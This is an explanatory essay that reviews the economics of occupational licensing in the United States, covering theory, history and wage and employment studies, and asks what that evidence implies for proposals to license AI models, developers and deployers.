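# What the Evidence on Occupational Licensing Predicts About Licensing AI

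## Licenses, their alternatives and the proposals for AI

Occupational licensing makes it illegal to do certain work without a government's permission. In the United States, it covers surgeons, lawyers, barbers, cosmetologists and commercial drivers, among others. About one in five American workers holds a license. State legislatures defend licensing as a way to protect the public. Many economists suspect that it protects people already in the trade from competition at least as well, and they have spent decades testing both claims.

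People are now having the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2023, scholars, legislators and some AI companies have proposed that governments license AI systems, the companies that build them or the firms that use them. Researchers have decades of data on licenses for people but not on licenses of this kind, and it is hard to know how much of that data applies to AI.

### Four forms of regulation

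A license is one of the stricter ways to control who may sell something. Registration is the least strict. A worker must be on a government list before starting, but usually nobody tests the worker's competence. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives the example of construction contractors, who provide the state with a name, an address and a description of their services. Some registration laws also require a background check, proof of insurance or a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay if the worker defaults), according to the definitions behind the Minneapolis Fed's *Occupational Licensing Dashboard*, a public database of state rules.

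Certification restricts who may use a title but lets anyone do the work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, uses car mechanics as an example. In most places anyone may repair cars for money, but only mechanics who have met the certifying body's standard may advertise as certified. A car owner who thinks the title is worthless can hire a cheaper, uncertified mechanic.

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) defines an occupational license as a credential from a government agency that gives a person legal authority to do a specific job, usually after a formal proof of competence such as an examination. Barbers, for example, needed a license in all fifty states as of September 2020, according to *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (Plemmons and Timmons, 2021). People who work without a required license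 risk fines or imprisonment, according to the Labor and Employment Relations Association (LERA).

Approval regulation applies to products. For example, a company must run trials of a new drug, submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait for a decision before it may sell the drug. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires tests and then uses the data from them to decide whether the firm may proceed. This definition excludes the many rules that require testing or disclosure without giving anyone a veto, as well as the many that keep sellers out without requiring experiments.

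That order, from registration to approval, runs roughly from the least restrictive to the most. Oklahoma uses the same order for occupations, with registration below government certification and the occupational license at the top. One could argue for swapping the lowest two, since registration is mandatory for everyone in the trade and certification is optional, but almost anyone can register and not everyone can pass a certifying examination. Approval regulation ranks above the license because it applies to each new product. A state examines a barber once and doesn't review each haircut, whereas a drug company must return to the regulator with every new drug. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost comes from the required experiments rather than the decision itself.

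The name a statute gives a credential does not always show whether it is a license or a certification. A "certified nurse aide," for example, needs the credential to do the job in a federally regulated nursing home, so the National Governors Association counts it as a license. Physicians hold both a license from the state and a certification in their specialty from a private board, which hospitals value but the law does not require. Occupational licenses, the subject of almost all the research, are issued to individual workers, whereas business licenses are issued to firms or establishments. This distinction matters for AI because most applicants for a license would be companies.

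Nebraska has set criteria, which the National Governors Association quotes, for when a government should require a license rather than use a milder form of regulation. The potential harm to the public must be large enough to justify restricting entry. Practitioners must work independently, so that nobody can supervise them closely. It must be possible to define their work clearly enough to tell it apart from that of other regulated professions, and the work must not consist mainly of things that people generally regard as open to all. These criteria are sensible, but legislatures may not apply anything like them.

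### Getting and keeping a license

An applicant typically has to complete training, pass an examination and pay a fee. The R Street Institute's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026) reports averages of 362 days of education, one state examination and almost $300 in fees across the licenses it surveyed. The fee is a small part of the cost, since a year of training means tuition and, for most people, a year of reduced earnings. For low- and middle-income jobs, the institute reports requirements of nine months to almost two years of training or experience, an 11th-grade education and a minimum age of 18.

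Requirements for the same job vary considerably between states. When Plemmons and Timmons wrote in 2021, a barber needed 2,100 hours of education in Iowa and 800 in New Hampshire. Economists can compare strict states with lenient ones to see what effect the extra hours have.

When a state introduces a license, the law usually exempts people with enough experience in the trade from some or all of the new requirements, which is known as grandfathering. Carollo and colleagues describe several versions. Some statutes automatically license incumbents, the people already in the market. Others let incumbents substitute work experience for schooling, or keep practicing if they pass the examination. Each version requires more of newcomers than of incumbents, which gives incumbents a reason to favor the rule even when it doesn't benefit customers.

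A license also comes with a scope of practice, the list of tasks its holder may perform. Dentists and dental hygienists, for example, have different scopes. In medicine, the scope can include conditions on independence. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners often work under supervision or collaboration agreements with a doctor, according to a comparison of licensing rules in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. Within the limits of the license, hospitals often decide which procedures each clinician may perform on their premises, and they can withdraw that privilege.

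To keep a license, a worker must renew it, generally by paying a fee every year or few years and, in many occupations, by completing continuing education. The licensing board, which sets the occupation's entry requirements, also disciplines its members. A state medical board, for example, investigates complaints and can fine a doctor, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the license. Its actions go into a national database. On paper, then, licensing both screens people before they start work and monitors them afterwards. How well boards monitor them is a separate empirical question.

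### How common licenses are

Modern licensing statutes date from the late nineteenth century. Before that, private medical societies "licensed" physicians, and a doctor who practiced without their approval broke no law but could not use the courts to collect unpaid fees. In 1889 the Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's power to require a state license to practice medicine, and states went on to license many other occupations.

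Carollo and colleagues measured the growth of licensing using a database of state and federal laws on more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. They recorded whether the law required a license for each occupation in each state, then added up the share of national employment in the licensed jobs. By this count, licensing covered about 5 or 6 percent of American workers in 1950 and 23 percent in 2020. New laws account for much of the increase, but even if no state had passed another licensing law after 1950, the share would have reached about 12 percent because employment grew in jobs that already required a license.

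Survey data give a similar figure for today. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 21.6 percent of employed people hold a license. The share is 71.3 percent among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8 percent in legal occupations. It is 6.4 percent in computer and mathematical occupations, so the people who build AI systems work in one of the less licensed professional fields.

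The two totals are close partly by luck. The legal total counts every job in an occupation that the state licenses, even if the worker has no license, while the survey counts everyone who reports a license, even if they don't use it. A lawyer who now runs a bakery but keeps an active license is counted in the survey but probably not in the legal total. The LMI Institute's *Professional Certifications and Licenses Increase Earnings and Reduce Unemployment, New Data Shows* summarizes 2018 data in which 84.4 percent needed a certification or license for their job. Since only 24.1 percent of employed people held one, the 84.4 percent must be a share of holders, which means that about one holder in six had a credential the job did not require.

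Local and partial rules widen the gap. The legal database leaves out city licenses, which a survey respondent would naturally report. *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure* (Cramer and Nunn 2025) leaves Ohio out of its count of states that license electricians, because Ohio requires a license only of those who act as commercial contractors. The survey's licensing questions are only about a decade old, so it provides no earlier figures for comparison. The often repeated rise from 5 percent to 22 percent compares a figure based on laws with one based on interviews. The direction and rough size of the change are not in doubt, but a difference of a percentage point or two between such figures is not meaningful.

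Even on the lower estimates, licensing reaches about twice as many American workers as labor unions do. The United States licenses a considerably larger share of its workforce than Britain or France and a smaller share than Germany or Japan, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist, which cites a July 2026 paper by Jonathan Hartley and Morris Kleiner.

State certification and registration, the milder alternatives to licensing, each covered under 1 percent of employment even at their peak. States later replaced more than half of the certification and registration laws in the database with licenses. They permanently repealed fewer than 5 percent of the policies on record, sometimes after the occupation had all but vanished, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. Cramer and Nunn find that from 1950 to 2020, an occupation licensed in a state one year was still licensed there the next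 99.9 percent of the time. The data cover only occupations that at least one state regulated at some point, so they overstate how likely occupations in general are to become licensed. Still, this history matters for proposals to start with a light registration rule for AI, because such first steps have often led to licenses, which states have nearly always kept.

### What an AI license would attach to

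Suppose a clinic uses a chat system to renew prescriptions. The clinic is the deployer, the firm that uses an AI system to serve others. The system does part of a doctor's work. It may run on a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, which another company trained and which other customers use to write software or draft contracts. A government could require a license for the clinic, the system or the model.

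Licensing could apply to the firm that deploys the system. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) come closest to proposing this in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*. They would require firms to show that a high-risk system meets standards of security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability before anyone uses it. But their proposal also covers developers, since the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to "develop, sell, or use" the system.

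One option is to license the AI system itself as though it were a practitioner. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) explore this for medical AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, using doctors' and nurses' licenses as the model.

A government could instead license the frontier model or its developer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress in 2023 for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) quotes this proposal and disagrees with it.

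People in this debate use "license" loosely. Many of them want approval regulation for frontier models, in which a regulator studies test results and can refuse approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out such a scheme for frontier AI, notes that approval can be required to market a product and in some cases even to develop it. A barber, by contrast, needs no license to practice on a friend. The proposal for medical AI is much closer to occupational licensing in form, with examinations, a scope of practice and a disciplinary board, but it would still license a product rather than a person. A license for deployers resembles a business license, and the studies of barbers and nurses offer little direct evidence about those.

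According to the Brookings commentary, a license of any kind grants a privilege and imposes responsibilities. The privilege keeps others out, and the responsibilities are supposed to improve the service. Does licensing raise quality, restrict entry, or do both, and does the answer hold when the applicant is a machine or a company? Twelve months of compulsory training can keep out a capable person who needs an income. The same requirement makes no sense for software, and a large company can meet most paperwork requirements by hiring someone to handle them.

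## Economic theory: when a license helps and when it only restricts

In theory, a license can raise quality and restrict entry at the same time. An exam that keeps out bad surgeons also reduces the number of surgeons, so the rest can charge more. Economists long modeled these effects separately. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) combined them in one model, in which licensing reduces the supply of workers but can raise demand for them by improving quality. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how well buyers can judge quality and on who is harmed by bad work.

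### Sellers who know more than buyers

The standard argument for licensing starts with the used-car market. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined owners whose cars range in quality from 0 to 2, with every level equally common. An owner values a car at its quality, and would-be buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car should therefore change hands, but buyers can't judge a car until they own it, so all cars must sell at the same price.

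Suppose the price is 1. Owners of cars better than 1 keep them, so the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5. That is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw too, and the average falls again. At any price p, the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer. No car sells, and buyers and sellers lose the whole gain from trade, an average of half a unit per car.

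This is an extreme case with simple algebra. More generally, when buyers pay for average quality, the best sellers earn less than their work is worth and have the most reason to leave. Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains, diplomas, the Nobel Prize, and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. He did not separate credentials that inform buyers from credentials that bar people without them from doing the work, and much of the later argument is about that difference.

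Leland modeled licensing in a 1979 paper, *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*. The blog Healthcare Economist explains the model using physicians as the sellers. Their quality ranges from 0 to 1, and better physicians could earn more in other work. Patients can't tell them apart, so all physicians receive the same fee. A physician practices only if that fee at least matches what he or she could earn elsewhere. The market therefore contains everyone from quality 0 up to some cutoff, and the best physicians do other work.

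Now the state excludes every physician below a minimum standard. Average quality rises, so patients will pay more, and the higher fee can attract some of the better physicians who had stayed away. But patients lose the physicians below the standard, some of whom were worth what they cost. Leland concluded that a minimum standard raises welfare in some cases, although it is generally not the ideal remedy. It helps most where buyers care a lot about quality, higher prices deter few of them, and good quality is cheap to supply. Healthcare Economist doubts that good quality is cheap to supply in medicine.

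Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality generally causes this problem but found that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having. Showing that a market has the problem is therefore not enough to justify a license. Leland's result also depends on good sellers having the best alternatives outside the market. If good sellers have the worst alternatives, like a gifted violin teacher with no other trade, a low price doesn't drive them out first, and Metzger found that the market doesn't necessarily undersupply quality.

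### Training requirements and the buyers who lose

Many licenses require training as well as an examination, and Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, modeled that requirement. Sellers are tempted to skimp on work that clients can't check, a problem called moral hazard. Training reduces the temptation because it makes careful work easier. A training requirement can therefore raise total surplus (the value of the work to buyers minus what it costs to supply) when clients can't see how much training a seller has. When they can see it, the requirement makes some people worse off and nobody better off, because clients who want a well-trained worker could already choose one.

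Even when licensing raises total welfare in Shapiro's model, it tends to benefit people who value quality highly at the expense of those who don't. Someone who needs a simple will and would happily use a cheap adviser with six months of training has to pay for a lawyer with three years of law school. In a separate paper on reputation, Shapiro also found that even the best-chosen quality standard generally removes things that some consumers would like to buy.

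Members of a profession do not always see the removal of lower-quality options as a loss. *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962) describes a meeting of lawyers at which a colleague of Friedman's argued against strict admission standards. He said they were as absurd as forbidding carmakers to sell anything below the standard of a Cadillac. A member of the audience approved of the comparison and said that the country could not afford anything but Cadillac lawyers.

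Shapiro found that certification may also lead sellers to train more than is useful just to earn the better credential, and that the result can be worse than either a license or no rule. This is one of the few arguments for a license over certification that doesn't involve harm to third parties.

A more radical objection is that buyers may not need the protection. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions*, which the economist Jonathan Berk co-wrote, models professions where skill is scarce and demand is high. Clients know that some practitioners are charlatans, so they pay less for all of them. As Berk told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2018), "markets adjust to the presence of risk." Standards that drive out the charlatans reduce competition and raise prices, which leaves clients worse off. In the model, a minimum standard also lowers the total welfare of clients and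 practitioners, while disclosure of quality raises the total but still hurts clients. I would be wary of applying this to surgery, because the argument holds only if clients guess the share of charlatans about right, and it leaves out people who never agreed to take the risk.

### When sellers set the standard

So far we have assumed that whoever sets the standard weighs everyone's interests. Leland also concluded that if the profession sets the standard, it will probably be too high. A case with no quality differences shows why.

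Suppose five roofers work in a town and five equally good ones want to move in. Each job costs a roofer 50. The buyer who values a roof most would pay 140, the next 130, and so on down to 50 for the tenth. If all ten roofers work, competition pushes the price down to 50, and the buyers together gain 450. Now suppose the five incumbents get a pointless licensing exam introduced, exempt themselves through grandfathering, and fail every newcomer. With only five roofs for sale, the price can rise to 100. The incumbents then earn 250 above their costs, up from zero, and the buyers' gain falls from 450 to 100. Of the 350 that buyers lose, 250 goes to the incumbents and 100 is lost to everyone, because five roofs that buyers valued at or above cost are never built.

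A real examination usually also improves quality. But members of a profession benefit from the higher price, which for society is only a transfer from buyers to sellers. They therefore have a reason to keep raising the standard past the point where the gains in quality justify it.

To explain why a legislature would agree to restrict entry, Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Learning about any one policy takes time, and few voters will spend it to avoid a small loss. An industry with a lot at stake will pay for campaigns and lobbying. It will also tend to prefer a barrier to entry over a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter to share the subsidy. A license is an especially effective barrier because working without one is a crime. Stigler predicted that large, urban occupations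 without organized customers would get licenses earliest, but called the statistical results on this "not robust."

Friedman had made much the same argument about barbers, who think about barbering rules all year while their customers rarely do. People who fail to get a license go into other work and lose interest in fighting the rule, so opposition fades.

Friedman argued that the real control over entry to medicine was admission to medical school. Almost every state required doctors to have graduated from an approved school, and the states' lists were nearly always identical to the list kept by a council of the American Medical Association. In the 1930s the council wrote to the schools that they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and within a year or two every school had cut its intake, though the Depression may also have contributed. Friedman accepted that many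 doctors sincerely wanted better medicine, and did not think they were plotting to raise their incomes. But if there are fewer doctors, some patients will turn to untrained people, and the care the public receives can get worse even as licensed doctors get better.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that this theory of capture fits trucking and occupational licensing but does not easily explain the environmental and other "social regulation" that spread around the time Stigler was writing. Capture is therefore a serious worry for any rule that controls entry, but the theory is a less reliable guide to rules that mainly limit pollution or accidents.

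### License and certification compared

Friedman believed certification could provide nearly all the benefits of a license. Buyers who can't recognize a good practitioner can use certificates to find one, and those who prefer someone cheaper can still hire an uncertified practitioner. Certified sellers also can't raise their prices very far before customers switch to uncertified ones. A numerical example shows where this argument works and where it fails.

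In a simple example, half the sellers in a market are good and half are bad, and each can do one job. A good job is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 80. A bad job is worth 40 and costs 30. Both are worth doing, since the good job creates a surplus of 20 and the bad one a surplus of 10. Buyers who can't tell the sellers apart will pay at most 70, the average of 100 and 40. That doesn't cover a good seller's costs, so the good sellers leave. Buyers realize that only bad sellers remain and pay between 30 and 40. The surplus for each pair of one good and one bad seller is then 10, instead of the 30 it would be if both worked.

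If a license bars bad sellers, good sellers return and the surplus rises to 20. With certification instead, the surplus is 30, because good sellers can prove they are good and charge up to 100, while bad sellers still serve people who want a cheap job.

Now suppose each bad job also causes 50 of external harm, meaning harm to people other than the buyer and seller. Friedman's example is an incompetent physician whose treatment of one patient sets off an epidemic.

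| Rule | Who works | Surplus per pair, no external harm | Surplus per pair, 50 of external harm per bad job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Bad sellers only | 10 | −40 |
| Certification | Good and bad sellers | 30 | −20 |
| License | Good sellers only | 20 | 20 |

The license now ranks first instead of second. Certification still beats having no rule because it brings back the good sellers, but it doesn't stop the bad jobs. Someone who buys a bad job already knows it is bad and gets a bargain, while the neighbors bear the harm, so giving buyers more information would not help the neighbors.

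Whether certification or a license is better depends on external harm. Good sellers work under both rules, so only the bad jobs affect the comparison. Each bad job creates 10 of surplus for its buyer and seller. Certification is better if the job does less than 10 of harm to others, and the license is better if it does more.

Certification only works, however, if buyers notice and understand the certificate. If they ignore it, the market falls back to 10, and the license does better, with 20, even when nobody else gets hurt. Friedman considered it paternalistic to protect people from their own ignorance, and said that buyers who choose an uncertified seller "in full knowledge" have no complaint. But an unconscious patient in an ambulance lacks full knowledge, as does someone who has never heard of the certificate.

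### When the wrongdoer can't pay or nobody sues

Certification combined with liability (the duty to pay for harm one has caused) can also stop the bad jobs. Suppose that the market has certification and that courts make bad sellers pay for the full 50 of harm. An uncertified seller can charge at most 40 and now faces costs of 80, so he or she quits. The surplus is 20, the same as under the license. If the harm is only 5, the bad seller pays for it and stays in business, and the surplus is 25, which is higher than under the license. With perfect courts, certification plus liability would therefore never do worse than a license in this market.

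In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four considerations that should guide the choice between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Shavell put the argument into mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. An accident does harm h. Society wants the firm to minimize

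x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. But suppose the firm has assets y, and victims sue successfully with probability q. The firm will then minimize

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the firm's assets. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the firm takes too little care.

A firm's expected liability can be much smaller than the harm it might cause. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets could do $10 million of harm, and victims would sue half the time. The firm would expect to pay only $500,000 per accident. A $100,000 precaution that lowers the probability of an accident by five percentage points would prevent $500,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $25,000, so the firm wouldn't take it. In the market with good and bad sellers, a bad seller makes at most 10 per job. If victims sue over one bad job in ten, the seller's expected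 payment is 5 per bad job, so the bad seller stays in the market and the surplus returns to about minus 20.

Victims may not sue if the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread over so many people that none of them has enough reason to. Shavell gives health and environmental risks as examples, and notes that even a large firm's assets can be small compared with the harm it could do.

A safety standard that firms must meet before they may operate applies even to firms that couldn't pay for the harm they cause or might never be sued for it. Its weakness, in Shavell's model, is that the regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is and sets one standard to suit the average. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Firms know their own circumstances better than the regulator does, which favors liability. But regulators can know more about other things, such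 as how toxic a chemical is, and a standard can then correct for firms that underestimate the danger.

In the model, the best policy is usually to combine liability with a standard. Liability pushes the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set the standard lower than it would without liability. If firms can pay very little or are hardly ever sued, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone. No standard is necessary if firms can always pay and victims always sue.

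Shavell's argument supports safety rules in general, and a license is only one kind. A government could instead inspect firms, or require them to carry insurance or post a bond. Insurance helps when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it causes, and it excludes only firms that no insurer will cover, but it doesn't help when nobody sues.

### What a license needs in order to work

A license is clearly preferable to a milder rule only when buyers cannot judge quality in advance, the licensing test predicts performance, neither buyers nor courts can correct the harm from bad service, and the sellers do not run the regulator.

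Examining sellers is worthwhile only when the quality of their work is hard to judge. If buyers can see that a job will be bad, they will pay less or go elsewhere. This isn't enough when bad work can seriously harm other people, since a buyer may knowingly choose a cheap but dangerous job. But if bad work is easy to recognize, the government can prohibit it directly instead of examining everyone who wants to enter the trade.

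The test must also distinguish good sellers from bad ones. Suppose the licensing board in the earlier market flips a coin for each applicant. Half of those who pass are good and half are bad, as before, so buyers still pay at most 70 and the good sellers still leave. Only half of the bad sellers remain, and the surplus is 5 per original pair. It would be 10 with no rule, or with a certificate awarded by coin flip, because buyers can ignore the certificate. If each bad job also causes 50 of external harm, the coin-flip license raises the surplus net of harm from minus 40 to minus 20, but only because it halves the amount of work, and any arbitrary limit on the trade would also help in this way.

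Harm that buyers or courts can correct calls for something milder than a license. A customer who gets a bad haircut can go to another barber next month. If a contractor floods the neighbor's basement, the homeowner will probably face a claim that insurance can cover. The case for a license is much stronger when the damage is irreversible, falls on strangers, or is too large for the person responsible to pay for.

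It is hard to design a good licensing exam without relying on people who already sell the service. Friedman acknowledged that it is natural for plumbers to judge plumbers, since they know what competent plumbing looks like. But they also gain when fewer people pass. If a state keeps them off the licensing board, it may end up with a cruder exam. Putting them in charge may produce an expert exam that is harder than the public needs.

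## Studies of wages, prices and entry

Almost every study finds that licensed workers earn more than similar unlicensed ones, and recent American studies also find that an occupation has fewer workers in states that license it. Economists disagree about how large these effects are and whether the extra pay reflects scarcity, better skills or the kind of people who get licenses.

The evidence on entry is newer than the evidence on pay. In 2015, a report for the Obama administration found "compelling evidence" that licensing raises prices, but less evidence that it reduces the number of practitioners. The federal government had only recently added questions about licenses to its main employment survey. The blog Conversable Economist recommends Janna Johnson's *Occupational Licensing in the United States* (2026), in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, as an overview of the American research.

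### The same job in different states

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to weigh the costs of licensing against its benefits. They used survey answers from about 625,000 workers between 2015 and 2018, and counted workers as licensed if they held an active government-issued credential.

On average, licensed workers earn about 30 percent more than unlicensed ones, but they are also older, more educated and more likely to belong to a union. Kleiner and Soltas therefore compared cells, each made up of one occupation in one state, instead of individuals. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not. Subtracting the usual pay gap between the two states in other occupations from the gap for dental assistants would give an estimate of the license's effect on pay. Their calculation covers about 20,000 cells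 at once. It uses the share of workers in each cell who report a license, because legal definitions of occupations rarely match statistical ones.

This method assumes the differences between states are arbitrary. If Minnesota licenses dental assistants for a reason that also affects their pay, the estimate is wrong. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that they do not fully understand why states differ, and the Mercatus Center's *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* warns that licensing reforms tend to coincide with other political factors. Strong demand probably does not explain the higher pay in licensed occupations, because it should also bring in more workers, and these occupations have fewer.

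Kleiner and Soltas estimate that fully licensing an unlicensed occupation raises hourly wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, and reduces employment by 29 percent. These figures are changes in logarithms, which only roughly match percentages when the change is large, so the employment figure means about 25 percent fewer workers. Licensing also delays young workers' entry into the occupation by about 1.1 years, although it adds only 0.4 years of formal schooling.

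They then repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Comparison | Hourly wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +15% | −29% |
| Using only large differences in the licensed share | +17% | −20% |
| Adjusting for unions and private certification | +12% | −32% |
| Adjusting for each state's mix of jobs and people | +16% | −18% |
| Among similar occupations in the same state | +14% | −8% (not significant) |
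| Among states in the same region | +15% | −19% |

The wage estimate hardly changes, but the employment estimate varies by a factor of four. The smallest employment estimate comes from comparing similar occupations within a state, which suggests that part of the main estimate reflects differences between states in whole groups of similar occupations. Survey errors also affect the estimates, since about a third of workers in occupations that every state licenses report having no license. Kleiner and Soltas conclude that their estimates are probably somewhat too large.

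### From employment to welfare

Labor surveys don't measure quality, so Kleiner and Soltas infer the value of licensing from what people do. Getting a license takes time and money but raises a worker's pay. If the raise more than made up for the time and money, licensing would attract more people to the occupation. Licensed occupations instead attract fewer people, so workers are on balance worse off.

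In the model, a fall in the wage bill, the total that buyers spend on an occupation's work, means that consumers are worse off. This follows from the assumption that buyers can switch to other services fairly easily. If a service's price rises by more than its quality improves, they cut back so much that their total spending on it falls, whereas they spend more if the improvement outweighs the price rise.

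With their estimate of how hours respond to pay, the formula is roughly

change in surplus = (change in employment) / σ + 1.2 × (change in wage bill) / (ε − 1).

Here σ measures how readily people change occupations for better pay, and ε measures how readily buyers switch to other services. Kleiner and Soltas set both to 3, based on earlier research. Their welfare figures correspond to a fall in employment of about 24 percent, slightly less than the main estimate. Workers therefore lose 24/3, or about 8 percent. The wage bill changes by 15 + 3 − 24, or about −6 percent, so consumers lose a little under 4 percent. The total loss is about 12 percent of the occupation's surplus, which is the value the occupation creates compared with a world in which nobody may practice it. Workers bear about 70 percent of the loss and consumers 30 percent.

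Buyers value the licensed service more, and their higher willingness to pay offsets about 80 percent of the price increase. Getting the license costs workers about 11 percent of lifetime income, and higher wages make up for about 60 percent of that. New entrants bear the loss, while incumbents often receive the higher wages without having to train because they are grandfathered in.

The evidence that workers lose is much stronger than the evidence that consumers do, since the consumer loss is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 80 percent offset depends heavily on ε, dropping to 23 percent if ε is 1.5 and rising to 92 percent if ε is 6. Across the values of σ and ε that Kleiner and Soltas tried, the total loss ranges from about 8 to 22 percent and is not always statistically significant.

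This model also uses the wage as the "price", because the survey has no data on what customers pay. Farronato and colleagues had that data from an online market for home services and found higher prices where licensing was stricter.

### Occupations that every state licenses

These estimates cover occupations that only some states license, such as opticians and electricians. Kleiner and Soltas excluded doctors, lawyers and other occupations that every state licenses, because there is no state without licensing to compare against. The 12 percent loss is therefore not an estimate for licensing as a whole.

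They did, however, check whether the benefit to buyers varies with how common licensing is. They estimated the effect on willingness to pay separately for each occupation and plotted it against the share of its workers nationwide who hold a license. The effect is about zero for occupations licensed nowhere and rises to about 50 percent for those licensed everywhere. By the same welfare calculation, a 50 percent increase is large enough that licensing doctors and lawyers probably makes society better off. Licensing cashiers or waiters would probably cause a larger loss than the 12 percent average. Kleiner and Soltas conclude that deregulation should focus on occupations that few states license.

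The 50 percent figure comes from extrapolating a curve to occupations for which nobody can observe the unlicensed alternative. Individual occupations also vary widely around the curve, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

Another problem is that the calculation uses the same ε for every occupation. Suppose a license raises wages by 15 percent and total hours fall by 15 percent. If ε is 3, a 15 percent price rise should have cut hours by 45 percent, so the calculation implies that buyers now value the work 10 percent more. If ε is really 1, because people need the service and have no good substitute, buyers value it no more than before and are just paying more for it. Kleiner and Soltas report that the pattern holds with other values of ε, but the problem arises if ε differs between occupations. It probably does, since it is easier to do without an optician's help choosing frames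 than without a surgeon.

The model also leaves out harm to third parties and assumes that buyers do not misjudge what training is worth. Kleiner and Soltas mention passersby whom careless construction might injure, and homeowners who hire a handyman for a job that needs an electrician. They calculate that each year of required training would have to benefit outsiders by about 8.6 percent to offset the average loss. Buyers value a year of training at about 6 percent. Kleiner and Soltas consider an outside benefit that large implausible for opticians and similar occupations, but say there is little evidence either way. Arguments for licensing frontier AI models rest largely on harm to non-customers, so the 12 percent loss is weak evidence against licensing them, and the 50 percent gain is weak evidence for it.

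### How many people a license keeps out

Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, estimated how much licensing reduces employment in an occupation. They counted an occupation as licensed in a state if at least half of its workers there reported a license, and measured its size relative to the number of schoolteachers. Across whole states, licensing reduced relative employment by 17 to 19 percent. When they compared only counties along state borders, where local economies are similar but licensing laws differ, the reduction was 27 percent. It stayed between about 27 and 33 percent when they changed the comparison occupation, the source of licensing data or the year.

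Comparing neighboring counties removes many regional differences, but it may exaggerate the national effect. If a license leads a barber to work across the state line, the gap between the two sides grows by two, because one loses a barber and the other gains one, but the total number of barbers in the country stays the same. The border counties also come from fewer than twenty states and have higher shares of Black and Hispanic residents than the country as a whole.

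Blair and Chung's results for particular groups are much less reliable than their overall result. For Black men, the estimated effect was a 19 percent decrease across states but a statistically insignificant 9 percent increase at the borders. For white women, it was a 3 percent decrease across states and a 27 percent decrease at the borders. An older study by Law and Marks, which Blair and Chung cite, found that licensing laws from 1870 to 1960 did not reduce the employment of women and minorities.

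The Boston Fed's *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* (2023) found that licensing made workers 2.2 percentage points less likely to enter an occupation, a drop of 24 percent, but had no significant effect on whether they left one. Fees and minimum age and education requirements mattered most. A fee is an especially poor test of skill because it mainly excludes people who are short of money. Blair and Chung found no robust evidence that exams, training or other requirements reduced employment beyond the effect of requiring a license at all, so it is unclear which licensing requirements keep people out.

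Licenses also make it harder to move between states. Blair and Chung cite work by Johnson and Kleiner in which state-specific licensing reduced these moves by 36 percent, while national licensing had no negative effect. Kleiner and Soltas leave reduced mobility out of their welfare estimate and say that including it would make the loss larger.

### Scarcity, skill and selection

Blair and Chung report that most estimates of the licensing wage premium, the extra pay of licensed workers compared with similar unlicensed ones, fall between 6 and 15 percent. The newest studies, which have better data, give estimates nearer the bottom of that range. Kleiner and Soltas's estimate of 15 percent is therefore relatively high.

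Part of a wage premium might reflect selection. If a license discourages less capable people, average pay will rise even if no individual gets a raise. Kleiner and Soltas tested this by dividing workers into four groups according to how often similar workers change occupations. In the most mobile group, about 21 percent switch each year, so they have less time to recover the cost of a license. Licensing cut employment in this group by about half but had almost no effect on employment in the two least mobile groups. If selection explained the premium, the effect on wages should have differed greatly between groups, but wages rose by about 15 percent in both the most and least mobile groups. This is good evidence that selection does not explain most of the premium, although people within a group could still differ in ways the survey does not capture.

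The remaining explanations are scarcity and skill. A wage premium alone is not enough to distinguish between them, because employers pay more both for workers who are hard to replace and for workers who are better at the job. If Kleiner and Soltas are right that buyers' willingness to pay offsets most of the price increase, much of the premium reflects something buyers value, and it would be a mistake to treat all of it as monopoly profit.

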